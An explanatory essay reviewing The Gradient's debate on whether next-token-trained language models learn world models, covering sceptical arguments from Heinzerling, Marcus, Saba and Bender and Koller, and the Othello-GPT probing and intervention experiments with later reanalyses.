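# The Gradient's essays on whether large language models learn world models

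## The question and the sceptics' case in The Gradient, 2019 to 2021

The Gradient is a non-profit online magazine about artificial intelligence. Students and researchers at the Stanford AI Laboratory founded it in 2017, and volunteers run it. Between 2019 and 2025 it published several essays that disagree about whether a system that learns only to predict the next word of a text can come to model the world the text is about.

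A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. During training, the network computes these probabilities for a partial sentence, and an algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the token that actually followed a little more probable. Training repeats this step an enormous number of times. Nobody programs in the definition of a noun or the fact that trophies are solid objects.

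Two rival explanations exist for how networks trained this way write fluent prose and working code. Kenneth Li (2023) named both in the title of *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* Surface statistics are correlations among tokens that do not reflect the process that produced the tokens. For example, "Athens" often appears near "Greek", so a sentence about growing up in Athens ends with a claim to speak Greek. A world model, in Li's sense, is an understandable internal model of that process. The two explanations usually predict the same output, which is a large part of why the argument has lasted.

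It also lasted because sceptics have made two sorts of claim and have not always distinguished them. Some are about behaviour, for example that such a system will not reliably count trophies. Others are about mechanism, for example that nothing inside the system represents a trophy, whatever it outputs. A later model can refute the first sort by counting trophies reliably, but refuting the second takes a different kind of evidence.

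### Right answers from the word "not"

Benjamin Heinzerling, a researcher at RIKEN AIP and Tohoku University in Japan, made the sceptical case in the magazine in August 2019, in *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text.) Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do simple intellectual tasks but was responding to involuntary cues from its handler. Heinzerling's evidence was an experiment on BERT, a network that learns by filling in hidden words, from Niven and Kao (2019), *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*.

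The task gives the system a claim, a reason, and two possible pieces of background knowledge, and the system must pick the one that makes the reason support the claim. For example, the claim might be that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason that people can choose not to use it. The right answer is then that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. Guessing would get 50% right. After further training on 1,210 examples, BERT reached 77%, three points below people who had no training in the task.

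Niven and Kao doubted this result. They deleted the claim and the reason and showed BERT only the two candidate answers. BERT still reached 71%, even though there was no argument left to assess, because certain words in the answers hinted at which one was correct. In 64% of the items, only one candidate contained "not", and in those items picking that candidate was right 61% of the time. Niven and Kao then added a copy of every item with the claim negated and the correct answer swapped, so that each cue word appeared as often in wrong answers as in right ones. BERT's best score fell to 53% and its average to 50%.

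The 77% and the 71% are the best results from twenty training runs. The medians are 71.2% and 67.5%, so in a typical run the actual argument added less than four percentage points.

This is a sound lesson about scores but a weaker one about what language models can represent. A classifier trained on a small data set with a superficial cue learned to use the cue, which leaves open what the same network would have done without it. Heinzerling drew the more careful lesson that researchers should assume a well-performing model has learned nothing useful until somebody shows otherwise. He proposed tests such as shuffling the input, replacing the content words, or checking that the answers stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning does not. He also had what he called a minor gripe about the term "probing", which usually refers to training a small classifier on a network's internal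 activations to find out what information they hold. Niven and Kao had not done this, but the technique later became central to the dispute over Li's essay.

### GPT-2 and the trophies

Five months later, Gary Marcus (2020) criticised an actual next-word predictor in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 had 1.5 billion adjustable parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million websites. Marcus, a cognitive scientist in Noam Chomsky's nativist tradition, treated it as a test of John Locke's idea that learning from experience is nearly all a mind needs. GPT-2 has no built-in grammar and no built-in notion of objects, space or time, so if it understood language, that would support Locke's idea.

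Marcus granted that GPT-2's prose was remarkably fluent and usually stayed on topic, but he found errors when he tested whether it could keep track of things. When one trophy was added to two on a table, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It gave 24 as the number of cookies on four plates that held one each. It completed "I grew up in Athens" with fluent Greek, but got only one of five other places right, presumably because less text had been written about them. For Hamburg, it answered fluent English. On a pilot benchmark that Marcus presented in December 2019, the model's accuracy was about 20.6%.

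Marcus argued from these failures that prediction does not equal understanding. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had told The New Yorker that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus replied that people constantly understand sentences they did not predict, as Shakespeare's audience presumably did not predict "a summer's day", and that to comprehend a sentence is to interpret it by working out what has happened to whom.

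That reply does not fully answer Sutskever. He had said that perfect prediction would be sufficient for understanding, and people who understand without predicting show only that prediction is not necessary for it. The trophy example does not help the reply either. Someone who writes that sentence will nearly always go on to write "three", so GPT-2's "five" was a bad prediction as well as a bad inference. The examples do show that GPT-2 predicted poorly precisely where good prediction requires keeping track of a situation, but nobody could tell from GPT-2 whether a better predictor would have to keep track.

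Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, repeated the test in 2022. In *My Bet*, he gave an advanced version of GPT-3 nine of the prompts that GPT-2 had failed, along with a similar prompt for each in case OpenAI had patched the published ones. The model answered three to the trophy prompt and four to the cookie prompt. Alexander counted between five and seven of the nine answers as correct, depending on strictness. He also tried six prompts from a second list, which Marcus had since co-written, of failures by the original GPT-3. When asked to get a table through a narrow doorway, the original model had sawed the door in half, while the newer one took the legs off the table. Alexander gave the newer model 4.5 out of 6 on these prompts.

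The test falls short of a benchmark because it had only fifteen prompts and Alexander, who marked the answers, had a bet on the outcome. Some of his marking is also debatable. The model still had someone who grew up in Trenton speaking fluent Spanish, which Alexander defended on the ground that nobody from New Jersey boasts of speaking fluent English. Even so, by 2022 a larger model in the same family could do most of the things that GPT-2 could not do in January 2020, and that Marcus had offered as signs that the approach was failing.

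Alexander granted that if someone fixed one silly habit of ELIZA, the keyword-matching chatbot of the 1960s, it would still be fair to say that ELIZA had no real intelligence. Marcus might likewise be right that GPT models lack something people have, but then none of his examples had been evidence for it, since each failure went away with the next model or the one after. This seems right, and it leaves Marcus's thesis unrefuted but without the examples he gave for it.

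### Three arguments that no amount of data will do

Walid Saba, a computer scientist who founded the company Ontologik.AI, did not rest his case on errors. Saba (2021), in *Machine Learning Won't Solve Natural Language Understanding*, which came out in August of that year, offered arguments in principle, each of them meant to be enough on its own. Before giving them he describes what he calls the missing text phenomenon, which he places at the heart of every difficulty in understanding language. Speakers leave out whatever they can assume the listener already knows, so a listener has to restore the missing part to recover the thought. Saba sets the bar high here: there is one thought behind an utterance, and approximately recovering it does not count. (People get one another approximately right all the time, and nobody concludes that they do not understand language.)

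His boldest argument builds on this phenomenon. Mathematicians have shown that a system can learn from data only if the data is compressible, meaning it contains enough redundancy, so machine learning is compression. But understanding means uncompressing what the speaker compressed. Saba concludes that machine learning and understanding are contradictory.

The argument relies on two different meanings of "compression". A speaker compresses a thought by leaving out what the listener can supply, while training compresses a large body of text by finding regularities in it. Compressing text in this way doesn't prevent a model from recovering what a speaker left out, and there is good reason to think it helps. If a predictor gives probability *p* to the token that comes next, a suitable code can store that token in about −log₂ *p* bits. Better prediction is therefore better compression, and the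 same predictor can also decompress the text.

A text might read, "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too small. What was too small? The…" A predictor that doesn't capture how containers work gives "trophy" and "suitcase" equal probability, so it needs one bit to encode the correct word, "suitcase". A predictor that gives "suitcase" a probability of 99% needs about 0.014 bits, because it uses common knowledge that the writer left out. Ordinary text often omits such knowledge, so having it helps a predictor compress the text very well.

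This answers the claim of contradiction, but it does not show that networks understand. Training rewards background knowledge only where it affects which words come next, and even there a network might get most of the same benefit from many local associations about luggage. Whether networks learn the knowledge or the associations is an empirical question, contrary to Saba's conclusion.

Saba himself uses the trophy sentence in his argument about statistics. It is a well-known example from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a 2012 test built on ambiguous pronouns. The sentence is "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too small", and a second version replaces "small" with "big". Saba holds that opposites occur in the same contexts with equal probability, so the two sentences are equivalent to a statistical system, while any four-year-old can see that "it" is the suitcase in the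 first and the trophy in the second. He estimates that a system would need about 40,000,000 variations to learn the difference from examples, because it has no category of containers and would have to learn about bags, briefcases and suitcases separately.

Both steps are weak. Opposites may share their immediate neighbours, but the wider passages around them differ. For example, a person whose suitcase is too small looks for a larger one. Networks also group similar words, contrary to the assumption behind the figure of 40 million. Even Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, whose sceptical argument comes next, write in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that it is well established that vector representations of words pick up word classes, including similarity of meaning.

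The Winograd Schema Challenge consists of sentence pairs of this kind. Gary Marcus and four co-authors published a 2023 paper titled "The defeat of the Winograd schema challenge", which is cited in *WinoWhat* (2025), a collection of reworded puzzles of the same type. Recent work examines how much success on the puzzles shows. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) compares language models of up to 70 billion parameters with specialised systems built to work out what pronouns refer to. The specialised systems do relatively poorly on the Winograd puzzles, but they beat the language models on certain pronouns in text that wasn't written as a test. Models of that size are much weaker than the strongest of 2026, so the comparison doesn't establish a limit on what language models can do. It does suggest that solving Winograd puzzles and interpreting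 pronouns in ordinary text are different skills, a distinction Heinzerling would have recognised.

Two later papers also pursue a version of Saba's worry. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) reports that language models' predictions do not reliably separate impossible events from merely improbable ones. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) sets out to measure whether models take account of constraints that a question leaves unstated, which is close to what Saba called the missing text. Both papers examine how often and under what conditions models fail. Saba's broader claim that statistics cannot even approximate semantics no longer holds.

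Saba's remaining argument comes from logic. The extension of an expression is the thing it picks out, and its intension is, roughly, the way it picks that thing out. "Aristotle" and "the tutor of Alexander the Great" have the same extension, but swapping one for the other can make a true sentence false. A historian may wonder whether Aristotle was the tutor of Alexander the Great without wondering whether Aristotle was Aristotle. Saba argues that neural networks cannot represent such differences because they work on numerical vectors and are therefore purely extensional.

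It is not clear why the "therefore" should hold. A computer stores the expressions "16" and "7 + 9" as numbers too, and easily keeps them apart. A language model receives "Aristotle" and "the tutor of Alexander the Great" as different strings of tokens, so if anything it has to learn that they refer to the same man. Bender and Koller make the opposite complaint to Saba's, that a language model has only the expressions and no access to what they refer to. The two complaints can hardly both explain why machines fail to understand.

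Saba's position softened. In *Symbolic and Language Agnostic Large Language Models* (2023), he granted that large models had clearly shown that one can get a handle on syntax and "quite a bit of semantics" from the bottom up. *Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language* (2023) and *Reinterpreting 'the Company a Word Keeps'* (2024) still list intensional contexts among the difficulties, but the claim is now that models "will often fail" there. A tendency to fail can be measured, and a system that sometimes succeeds is incompatible with a proof that success is impossible. He still made the same complaint about mechanism, that whatever these networks have learned is buried in weights, none of which means anything by itself.

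### The octopus and the parrot

In 2023 Li wrote that some researchers thought next-word training could not yield meaning, and the philosophical work he cited was Bender and Koller's. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between expressions and something outside language. They write this relation as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that a speaker can use *e* to evoke. To understand is to get from *e* to *i*. They argue that a language model cannot learn this relation from its training data, however much of it there is, because the data contains only expressions.

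They illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat over an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is superb at statistics and learns to predict how B answers A. One day it cuts the cable and poses as B. It handles small talk well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks about B's experiences with it, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!", and A finds this meaningful because A supplies the meaning. Then a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and begs for help in making a weapon. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with any object.

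The story supports two different kinds of conclusion. One is a forecast that a system trained on form alone will eventually say something useless in a new situation. Bender and Koller tested this by typing the bear emergency into GPT-2, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Forecasts of this sort have held up poorly. A commenter on *hunting undead stochastic parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalls that Bender and Koller also claimed in the same paper that no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals". The table and the doorway in Alexander's rerun are a fair match for the bear and the sticks, since both require physical improvisation with the objects at hand. However, most assistants since 2022 have had extra training on human ratings, and many on images, so their successes are not a clean test of a thesis about form alone.

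The other conclusion is that the octopus does not understand even when it succeeds. No success could disprove this, because it is no longer a claim about what machines can do. Bender and Koller consider what would follow if translation systems trained only on unmatched text in two languages became as accurate as systems trained on matched translations. They admit this would seem to contradict them, but add that one could conclude instead that accurate translation does not require understanding.

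Bender and Koller also address an objection from programming. By their argument, a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub cannot learn what programs do, because it never sees one run. Yet real code contains unit tests, which state what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller reply that a learner able to recognise and use such tests has partial grounding as well as form. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formalised the question in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They proved that statements of equality are enough to recover the semantics of a language whose expressions keep one value in every context, but not enough for some languages whose expressions change value with context. They make no strong claims about natural language. The concession about unit tests matters because ordinary prose is full of sentences that describe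 a situation and then its outcome. If a unit test counts as a little grounding, it is hard to say why those sentences should not.

Specialists already disagreed. In the philosophy section of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Christopher Potts, Thomas Icard and colleagues judged that scepticism about future models might be premature. They knew of no definitive reason why such models could not come to understand language, but thought it far from obvious that the models would.

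*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) popularised the phrase "stochastic parrot". Most of the paper concerns the environmental impact of large models and the prejudices in their training data. One passage describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together" sequences of linguistic forms according to probabilities, without any reference to meaning. The paper also argues that generated text is not grounded in communicative intent, "any model of the world", or a model of the reader's state of mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine cannot do so.

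This argument gives some reason to deny that language models have communicative intent, but very little reason to deny that they have a model of the world. A network can build an internal representation of something its training data never describes, because the representation makes prediction easier. Neither BERT's 77% nor GPT-2's answer of five trophies could show whether this happens, because that depends on the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. A network may score well by relying on the word "not", or score badly even though it has a real but patchy model of the situation, as a child might. To settle the question, researchers would have to take a network whose subject matter was fully known, look inside it for a representation of that subject matter, and alter the representation to see whether the predictions changed, as Li and his co-authors did with a board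 game.

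## Kenneth Li's essay and the Othello-GPT experiment

A game makes a good test because the "world" behind the text is only a position on a board, which a short program can work out from the moves. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) had already tried this with chess in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*. They trained a network with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on 200,000 games. Their notation gives the square a piece leaves and then the square it goes to, so they could test the network by giving it only the first half of a move. If the text stops at "f1" and a bishop stands there, a network that has kept track of the pieces should continue with a square that the bishop can reach. The network predicted a legal destination 97.7% of the time when prompted with the piece the players moved next, and 91.9% of the time when prompted with a different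 piece.

Toshniwal and colleagues studied only the network's answers, and a network can produce good answers in more than one way. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that a program could follow a game of tic-tac-toe perfectly with a lookup table of move sequences, but few people would call that a model of the game.

Kenneth Li's January 2023 essay in The Gradient describes an experiment in which researchers examined the inside of the network. The essay is a popular account of a conference paper by Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), *Emergent World Representations*, and opens with a parable. Two friends play the board game Othello near an open window, speaking only to call out their moves. A crow outside, which cannot see the board, begins to call moves too, and they are almost always legal. One of the friends then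 finds two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like the current position. The other rearranges the seeds as a prank, and the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

The crow stands for the network, the moves it overhears for the training data, and the seeds for the network's activations. Finding the seeds corresponds to training a probe, a small additional network that reads the board from the activations. The prank corresponds to an intervention, in which researchers change the activations while the network runs. The parable makes finding the board look easier than it was, because anyone can see that seeds form a grid, whereas Li and his co-authors had to train probes to recover the board.

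### The rules and one position

Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Every move must flip at least one of the opponent's discs by sandwiching it in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. (Li writes "more than one" in the essay, which is a mistake because Black's first move always flips exactly one disc.) A player with no such move misses a turn (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026, *From States to Dynamics*). The game ends when neither player can move, and whoever has more discs wins.

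In the paper's notation, letters are rows and numbers are columns. Suppose Black opens at E3. This traps the white disc on E4 against the black one on E5, so E4 turns black. White answers at D3, which traps D4 and turns it white. The middle of the board now looks like this:

| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | | | | | |
| **D** | | White | White | White | |
| **E** | | Black | Black | Black | |

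Black may play C2, C3, C4, C5 or C6. C4, for example, is legal because D4 below it is white and E4 below that is black.

The move list so far is "E3, D3". It contains no colours, and it will never contain "D4", because the four centre squares are full from the start. To know that D4 is now white, one has to know the starting position and work out what each move did.

### Training on moves alone

Othello-GPT has 8 layers, each with 8 attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier moves). At every layer, it represents each move as 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square a player can move to. The tokens are arbitrary labels, and nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to C5, or that there is a board.

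Li and colleagues trained two versions of Othello-GPT: a synthetic model on 20 million games of random legal moves, and a championship model on about 140,000 games between human tournament players. They trained both only to predict the next move, not to win.

The researchers then tested the network on games held back from training, checking at every step whether its most probable next move was legal. The move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the model trained on synthetic games and 5.17% for the model trained on championship games. Before training, the figure was 93.29%.

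The 0.01% figure covers only the move that the network ranks first, which is nearly always legal. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability the synthetic model gives to illegal moves rises as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

Othello-GPT is unlikely to have memorised the games, because Othello has far too many, but Li and colleagues also tested the possibility. Black has four possible opening moves, and they trained another network on 20 million games, none of which opened at C5. This excluded a quarter of all possible games. On games that did open at C5, the network's error rate was 0.02%, although it had no memorised games with that opening to draw on. Some boards in the withheld games also arise in other games through a different order of moves, but this hardly supports the memorisation explanation, since the network receives only moves and never a board.

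The test does not rule out that a network relies on many correlations between moves, such as which squares tend to become playable after which others. These correlations could carry over to games outside its training data, and they would still be surface statistics in Li's sense.

### Reading the board with probes

For each of the 64 squares, Li and colleagues trained a classifier, called a probe, to predict from the network's activations after a given move whether the square was black, white or empty. They first tried linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of the activations, and the error rate was at least 20% at every layer. They then tried nonlinear probes, which have one extra layer of processing. At the network's seventh layer, these mislabelled only 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

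*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) argues that researchers should compare any probe score with a floor, meaning what simple inputs already predict. For Othello-GPT, a rough floor can be calculated from which squares are occupied. This takes no knowledge of the rules, because a square is occupied if it is in the centre or has been named in the move list. About 47% of squares are occupied on average, so a probe that identified them all but guessed their colours at random would be wrong about 23.5% of the time. The best linear probe had an error rate of 20.4%, only slightly better, so it had learned very little about colour. The 1.7% error rate is far below the floor, and simple inputs don't readily account for it because colour depends on every flip since the start of the game.

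The probes identified the colours of the four centre squares better than chance, even though those squares never appear in the move lists. Guessing on those squares alone would have added about three percentage points to the error rate, and the total error rate was lower than that.

A more serious worry is that a nonlinear probe can compute part of the board state itself instead of reading it from the network. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes evidence that nonlinear probes are more prone than linear ones to memorise patterns in their own training data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise cautions that in this experiment the probe, rather than the network, may have computed the board. (Later researchers found that a linear probe works after all if it labels discs by whether they belong to the player about to move.) The random network partly answers this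 worry. Its activations also carry traces of the moves, so a probe that could reconstruct the board from such traces should have succeeded there too. But training might have given the network a clearer record of the moves, from which a probe could compute the board.

Li's essay also includes a picture that plots each square as a point, positioned by the weights of its probe, with lines joining neighbouring squares. For the trained network, the points form something like a cloth draped over a ball, and Li took this as a sign that training had produced a geometry resembling the board. Li and colleagues are more guarded in the paper, noting that even the random network gives a jumbled version of the grid and that the shape may reflect correlations between neighbouring squares. The picture is suggestive, but the error rates are much better evidence.

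### Changing the board inside the network

Even a perfect probe can show only that a network contains information, not whether the network uses it. Belinkov calls this a main limitation of the method, since researchers train the probe separately from the network. He describes experiments in which probes recovered properties that were useless for the network's task. Researchers can test whether a network uses the information by changing it and seeing whether the output changes.

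In the position above, with Black to move, the researchers could alter the activations so that the probe reads D4 as black. C4 would then be illegal, because no white disc would lie between it and E4. D2 would become legal because it traps D3 against D4, and D6 because it traps D5 against D4. The legal moves would therefore change from C2, C3, C4, C5 and C6 to C2, C3, C5, C6, D2 and D6. A network that uses its internal board should predict the new set, while one that relies on correlations among moves should keep its original prediction, since the move list is still "E3, D3".

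To make the change, Li and colleagues used the procedure that trains a probe, but turned it around. In training, the activations stay fixed and an algorithm adjusts the probe until its answer matches the board. In the intervention, the probe stays fixed and the algorithm adjusts the activations until the probe reports the board that the researchers want. Each step is

*x′* = *x* − *α* · ∂*L*(*p*(*x*), *B′*) / ∂*x*

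where *x* is the list of activations, *p*(*x*) is what the probe reads from it, *B′* is the desired board, *L* measures how far the reading is from that board, and *α* sets the size of the step. Researchers had used probes in this way before. Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment that used them to improve a language model's handling of singular and plural verbs.

Editing the activations at a single layer was not enough, because the activations for earlier moves still encoded the old board and attention brought that information back in. In one case the paper shows, the flipped disc had returned to its old colour by the next layer. The researchers therefore repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth to the eighth, always on the activations for the latest move.

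They tried this on 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it cannot. If the altered board allowed six moves, they took the network's six most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. In the D4 example, a network unaffected by the edit would normally make four errors, wrongly including C4 and a stray sixth move and missing D2 and D6. On the reachable boards, the unedited predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the altered boards, and the intervention reduced this to 0.12. On the unreachable boards, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

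These averages overstate the errors because the scoring counts every wrong square twice, once for the move the network included and once for the move it left out. An average of 0.12 means that at most 60 of the 1,000 reachable boards produced any mistake, and 0.06 means at most 30 of the unreachable ones.

The unreachable boards are the more demanding test because no sequence of moves leads to them, so the network cannot have learned any statistics about what usually follows. The example with D4 turned black is unreachable because White always has at least three discs after its first move, and here it has only two. The network did slightly better on these boards than on the reachable ones, which is hard to explain if it was relying on familiar positions. Li added this test, the strongest piece of evidence in the essay, on 31 January 2023, after the essay was first published.

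When Li and colleagues edited only the deepest layers, the probe decoded the new board but the network's predictions did not adapt to it, apparently because too few layers were left to work out the new legal moves. If the edits repeated over five layers had simply pushed the output towards the desired answer without using the board, these late edits should have worked at least as well. This suggests that the later layers compute legal moves from something that functions as a board. It remains unclear how general that computation is and whether the network always relies on it.

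### Latent saliency maps

The same technique gives a way to ask which discs a prediction depends on. The researchers pick a predicted move and note its probability. They then flip each disc on the internal board in turn, and record how much the probability falls each time. Colouring the squares by these differences produces what they call a latent saliency map. ("Latent" because it concerns the internal board, where most such maps concern the input.)

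If the network treats the five legal moves about equally, the probability of C4 in the original position should start at around 20%. Flipping either D4 or E4 makes C4 illegal, so both squares should stand out. Flipping D3 leaves C4 legal and should matter little. The synthetic model's maps look like this, with high values on the discs that make a move legal and usually low values elsewhere. Many other squares also stand out in the championship model's maps, which makes sense because tournament players consider the whole position when they choose moves. Li suggests that someone who had never heard of Othello might be able to work out the rule from the synthetic model's maps.

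A map made by flipping one disc at a time can mislead a reader when a move is legal for more than one reason. C3, for example, traps D3 against E3 and also D4 against E5. Flipping any one of these four discs leaves the other line intact, so C3 stays legal and the map may mark none of them as important. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this method reveals which discs are necessary for a move but misses those that are sufficient when there are alternatives.

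### What Li claimed and what he left out

Li's essay leaves out some of the paper's messier results. It omits the failure of the linear probes, the test with the missing opening, and the model trained on championship games, whose best nonlinear probe was wrong on 9.4% of squares and whose top-ranked move was illegal about one time in twenty. None of this overturns his conclusion, but a reader of the essay alone would not learn that the cleanest results came from a network trained on 20 million random games, or that the board was hard to read from the network. Li also introduced the crow as a large language model, which overstates the size of a network with about 25 million parameters, roughly a sixtieth of GPT-2's.

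Li declined to say whether the crow "understands" what it hears or is in any sense intelligent. He claimed only that it has a representation of the game that people can interpret and use to control its behaviour. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg later wrote that asking whether a network understands its input invites misunderstandings, but that experiments can settle whether it contains a world model. The AI researcher Andrew Ng went a little further, taking the Othello result as evidence that language models build world models and, in a qualified sense, understand the world. Wu (2026) discusses Ng's view in *Map Users and Mapmakers*. Wu accepts that the network has a board and uses it, but points out that someone who can use a map may be unable to draw one. The experiment does not show that the finished network could work out the rules of a different game from examples.

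Li also granted that Othello is a special case. The board shows everything about the earlier moves that determines which moves are legal next, and the researchers knew its form before they began. For real language models, he wrote, we know at best a small fraction of the world model that might lie behind the text. That makes it harder to decide what to probe for and to change one thing without disturbing others.

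The result bears on an argument Marcus had made in The Gradient three years earlier. He wrote that tracking objects and events over time is central to how people understand language, and that it lies outside GPT-2's scope. Following the state of D4, which starts black and turns white when somebody plays on a different square, is a very simple case of tracking an object over time. Othello-GPT did this imperfectly. Probes of moderate size read a square best when it had been in its current state for a while, and less well when it had just changed or had stayed the same for a long time. But Othello-GPT tracked the squares using the same kind of architecture and the same training objective as GPT-2, with no built-in notion of an object.

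Marcus may still have been right about GPT-2, which learned from messy text about everything rather than from 20 million error-free records of Othello games. But next-token prediction alone can't explain the failures he cited, because a network trained that way can learn to keep track of things when it has plenty of data and the rules are strict.

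## Whether Othello-GPT tracks the board or applies many local rules

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Melanie Mitchell (2025) recalls that the Othello experiment did not impress her at first, because the nonlinear probes might have worked out the board themselves from a compressed copy of the move list. A linear probe is too weak to do this, but Li's linear probes had failed to recover the board.

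### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes for disc colour had failed because the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it is black or white.

To see why, let *m* be +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let *t* be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. If +1 also stands for black and −1 for white, the colour of the disc is

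*c* = *m* × *t*

A linear probe can only compute a sum such as *am* + *bt* + *k*, which would have to be positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. A disc is black when *m* and *t* are both +1 or both −1. The sums for those two cases add up to 2*k*, so *k* must be positive. A disc is white when *m* and *t* differ, and the sums for those two cases also add up to 2*k*, so *k* must also be negative, which is impossible. A probe with one extra layer can compute the product of *m* and *t*, and presumably Li's nonlinear probes did. Mitchell's suspicion was therefore right in a small way, because the probe did some computation of its own, but that computation mostly just changed the labels.

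In Othello, a move is legal if it traps the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. Labelling discs "mine" and "yours" therefore lets the network use one rule instead of separate rules for black and white. The network seems to track whose turn it is by counting moves, since some of its attention heads attend only to every other move. Counting goes wrong when a player has to miss a turn, because the move list does not mark missed turns. Garg found that the network's top-ranked move was legal in 99.94% of positions overall but in 98.67% of those that followed a missed turn.

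With the new labels, the best linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly, more than even the nonlinear probes for black and white had managed. Nanda and colleagues then used the probe to change the board. Where Li's method adjusted the activations in many small steps, theirs adds one fixed vector at each layer:

*x′* = *x* + *αd*

Here *d* is the direction that the probe associates with "mine", "yours" or "empty" for the chosen square, and *α* sets the size of the edit. On Li's measure, the unedited predictions averaged 2.72 errors against the altered boards. Adding the vector reduced this to 0.10, slightly better than the 0.12 of Li's method. When used to erase discs, which Li had not tried, the vector reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

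Mitchell changed her mind about the evidence after this, and more so after she and some collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed.

Garg's baseline for the new labels, which accounts for who placed each disc and how long ago but never flips any discs, gets 81% of squares right. Garg's linear probe got about 99%, closing 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. The activations must therefore encode the flips in a form that a weighted sum can recover. Garg cautions that a baseline that approximated the flips with rules of thumb would score higher, so the probe would improve on it by less. This matters because other researchers were arguing that the network itself uses rules of thumb.

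### Rules for particular squares

A person following the game would update the board after every move, up to 60 times. Othello-GPT has only 8 layers, so it cannot do this. When it processes the latest move, each layer can use only what lower layers computed for the earlier moves. The complete board for move 39 exists only in the upper layers, which is too late for it to be the starting point for move 40, so the network has to work out the effects of all the moves largely in parallel.

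In mid-2024, four researchers in a training programme run with Nanda published a post about how it manages this. Their best guess was that it uses a bag of heuristics, meaning a large collection of local rules, each right in many cases. They based this on individual neurons, the small units inside each layer. One neuron in the second layer becomes active when somebody has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes the internal board towards marking B4, C4 and D4 as yours. (The player who made the move has by then become the opponent.)

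This rule is a reasonable guess. D4 is one of the four centre squares and never empty, so the line from A4 to D4 is full, and a move at the end of a full line has often just flipped the discs in it. But the guess can be wrong: if B4 already belonged to the player who moved, A4 traps nothing in that line, and C4 may still belong to the other side. Later layers then have to correct the mistake. The researchers saw the model's internal board change back and forth in the early layers, as one would expect if the model were combining the results of many fallible rules. The neuron also doesn't help with the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

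Another of their rules, which Mitchell also quotes, is that B4 is empty if its token has not appeared before A4. This rule is never wrong, because a square outside the centre is empty until somebody plays there. Nanda and colleagues had already found much the same mechanism. Attention heads in the first layer pass along which squares players have used, and after that step alone a probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. So a local rule can be exact, which the phrase "bag of heuristics" tends to hide.

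Nanda and colleagues themselves found some evidence against the view that the network first works out the board and then the moves. For each position, they looked for the earliest layer at which a probe read all 64 squares correctly, and the earliest layer at which the network's top-ranked moves were all legal. From about move 30, the network sometimes reached legal moves at an earlier layer than the one at which the probe could read the whole board, and this happened more often as the game went on. The result changed little when they required the probe to read only 90% of the board, or only the squares that make the moves legal. Late in the game, most squares are full and many of the empty ones are legal, so the network might be able to find legal moves with a cruder test, such as whether an empty square is surrounded by the right discs.

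Yet the network still used its internal representation of the board. When the researchers edited that representation in positions after move 30, the errors still fell from 1.99 to 0.11. They suggest that the network runs several procedures side by side, or makes a quick prediction in the early layers and refines it later using the board.

Mitchell takes the heuristics as a reason to doubt that Othello-GPT has a world model in the fuller sense. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, she describes the world models that underlie human understanding as "compressed, simulatable models" that capture causes and yield predictions. She borrows a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT that runs from a lookup table through a map and an orrery (a clockwork model of the planets) to a full simulator. Mitchell accepts that Othello-GPT's internal board is causal, because editing it changes the moves. But if the heuristics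 account is correct, she thinks the network resembles Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions fairly well by adding circles to circles. The network's model would be neither easy to use nor abstract, and it could not adapt to a 10-by-10 board.

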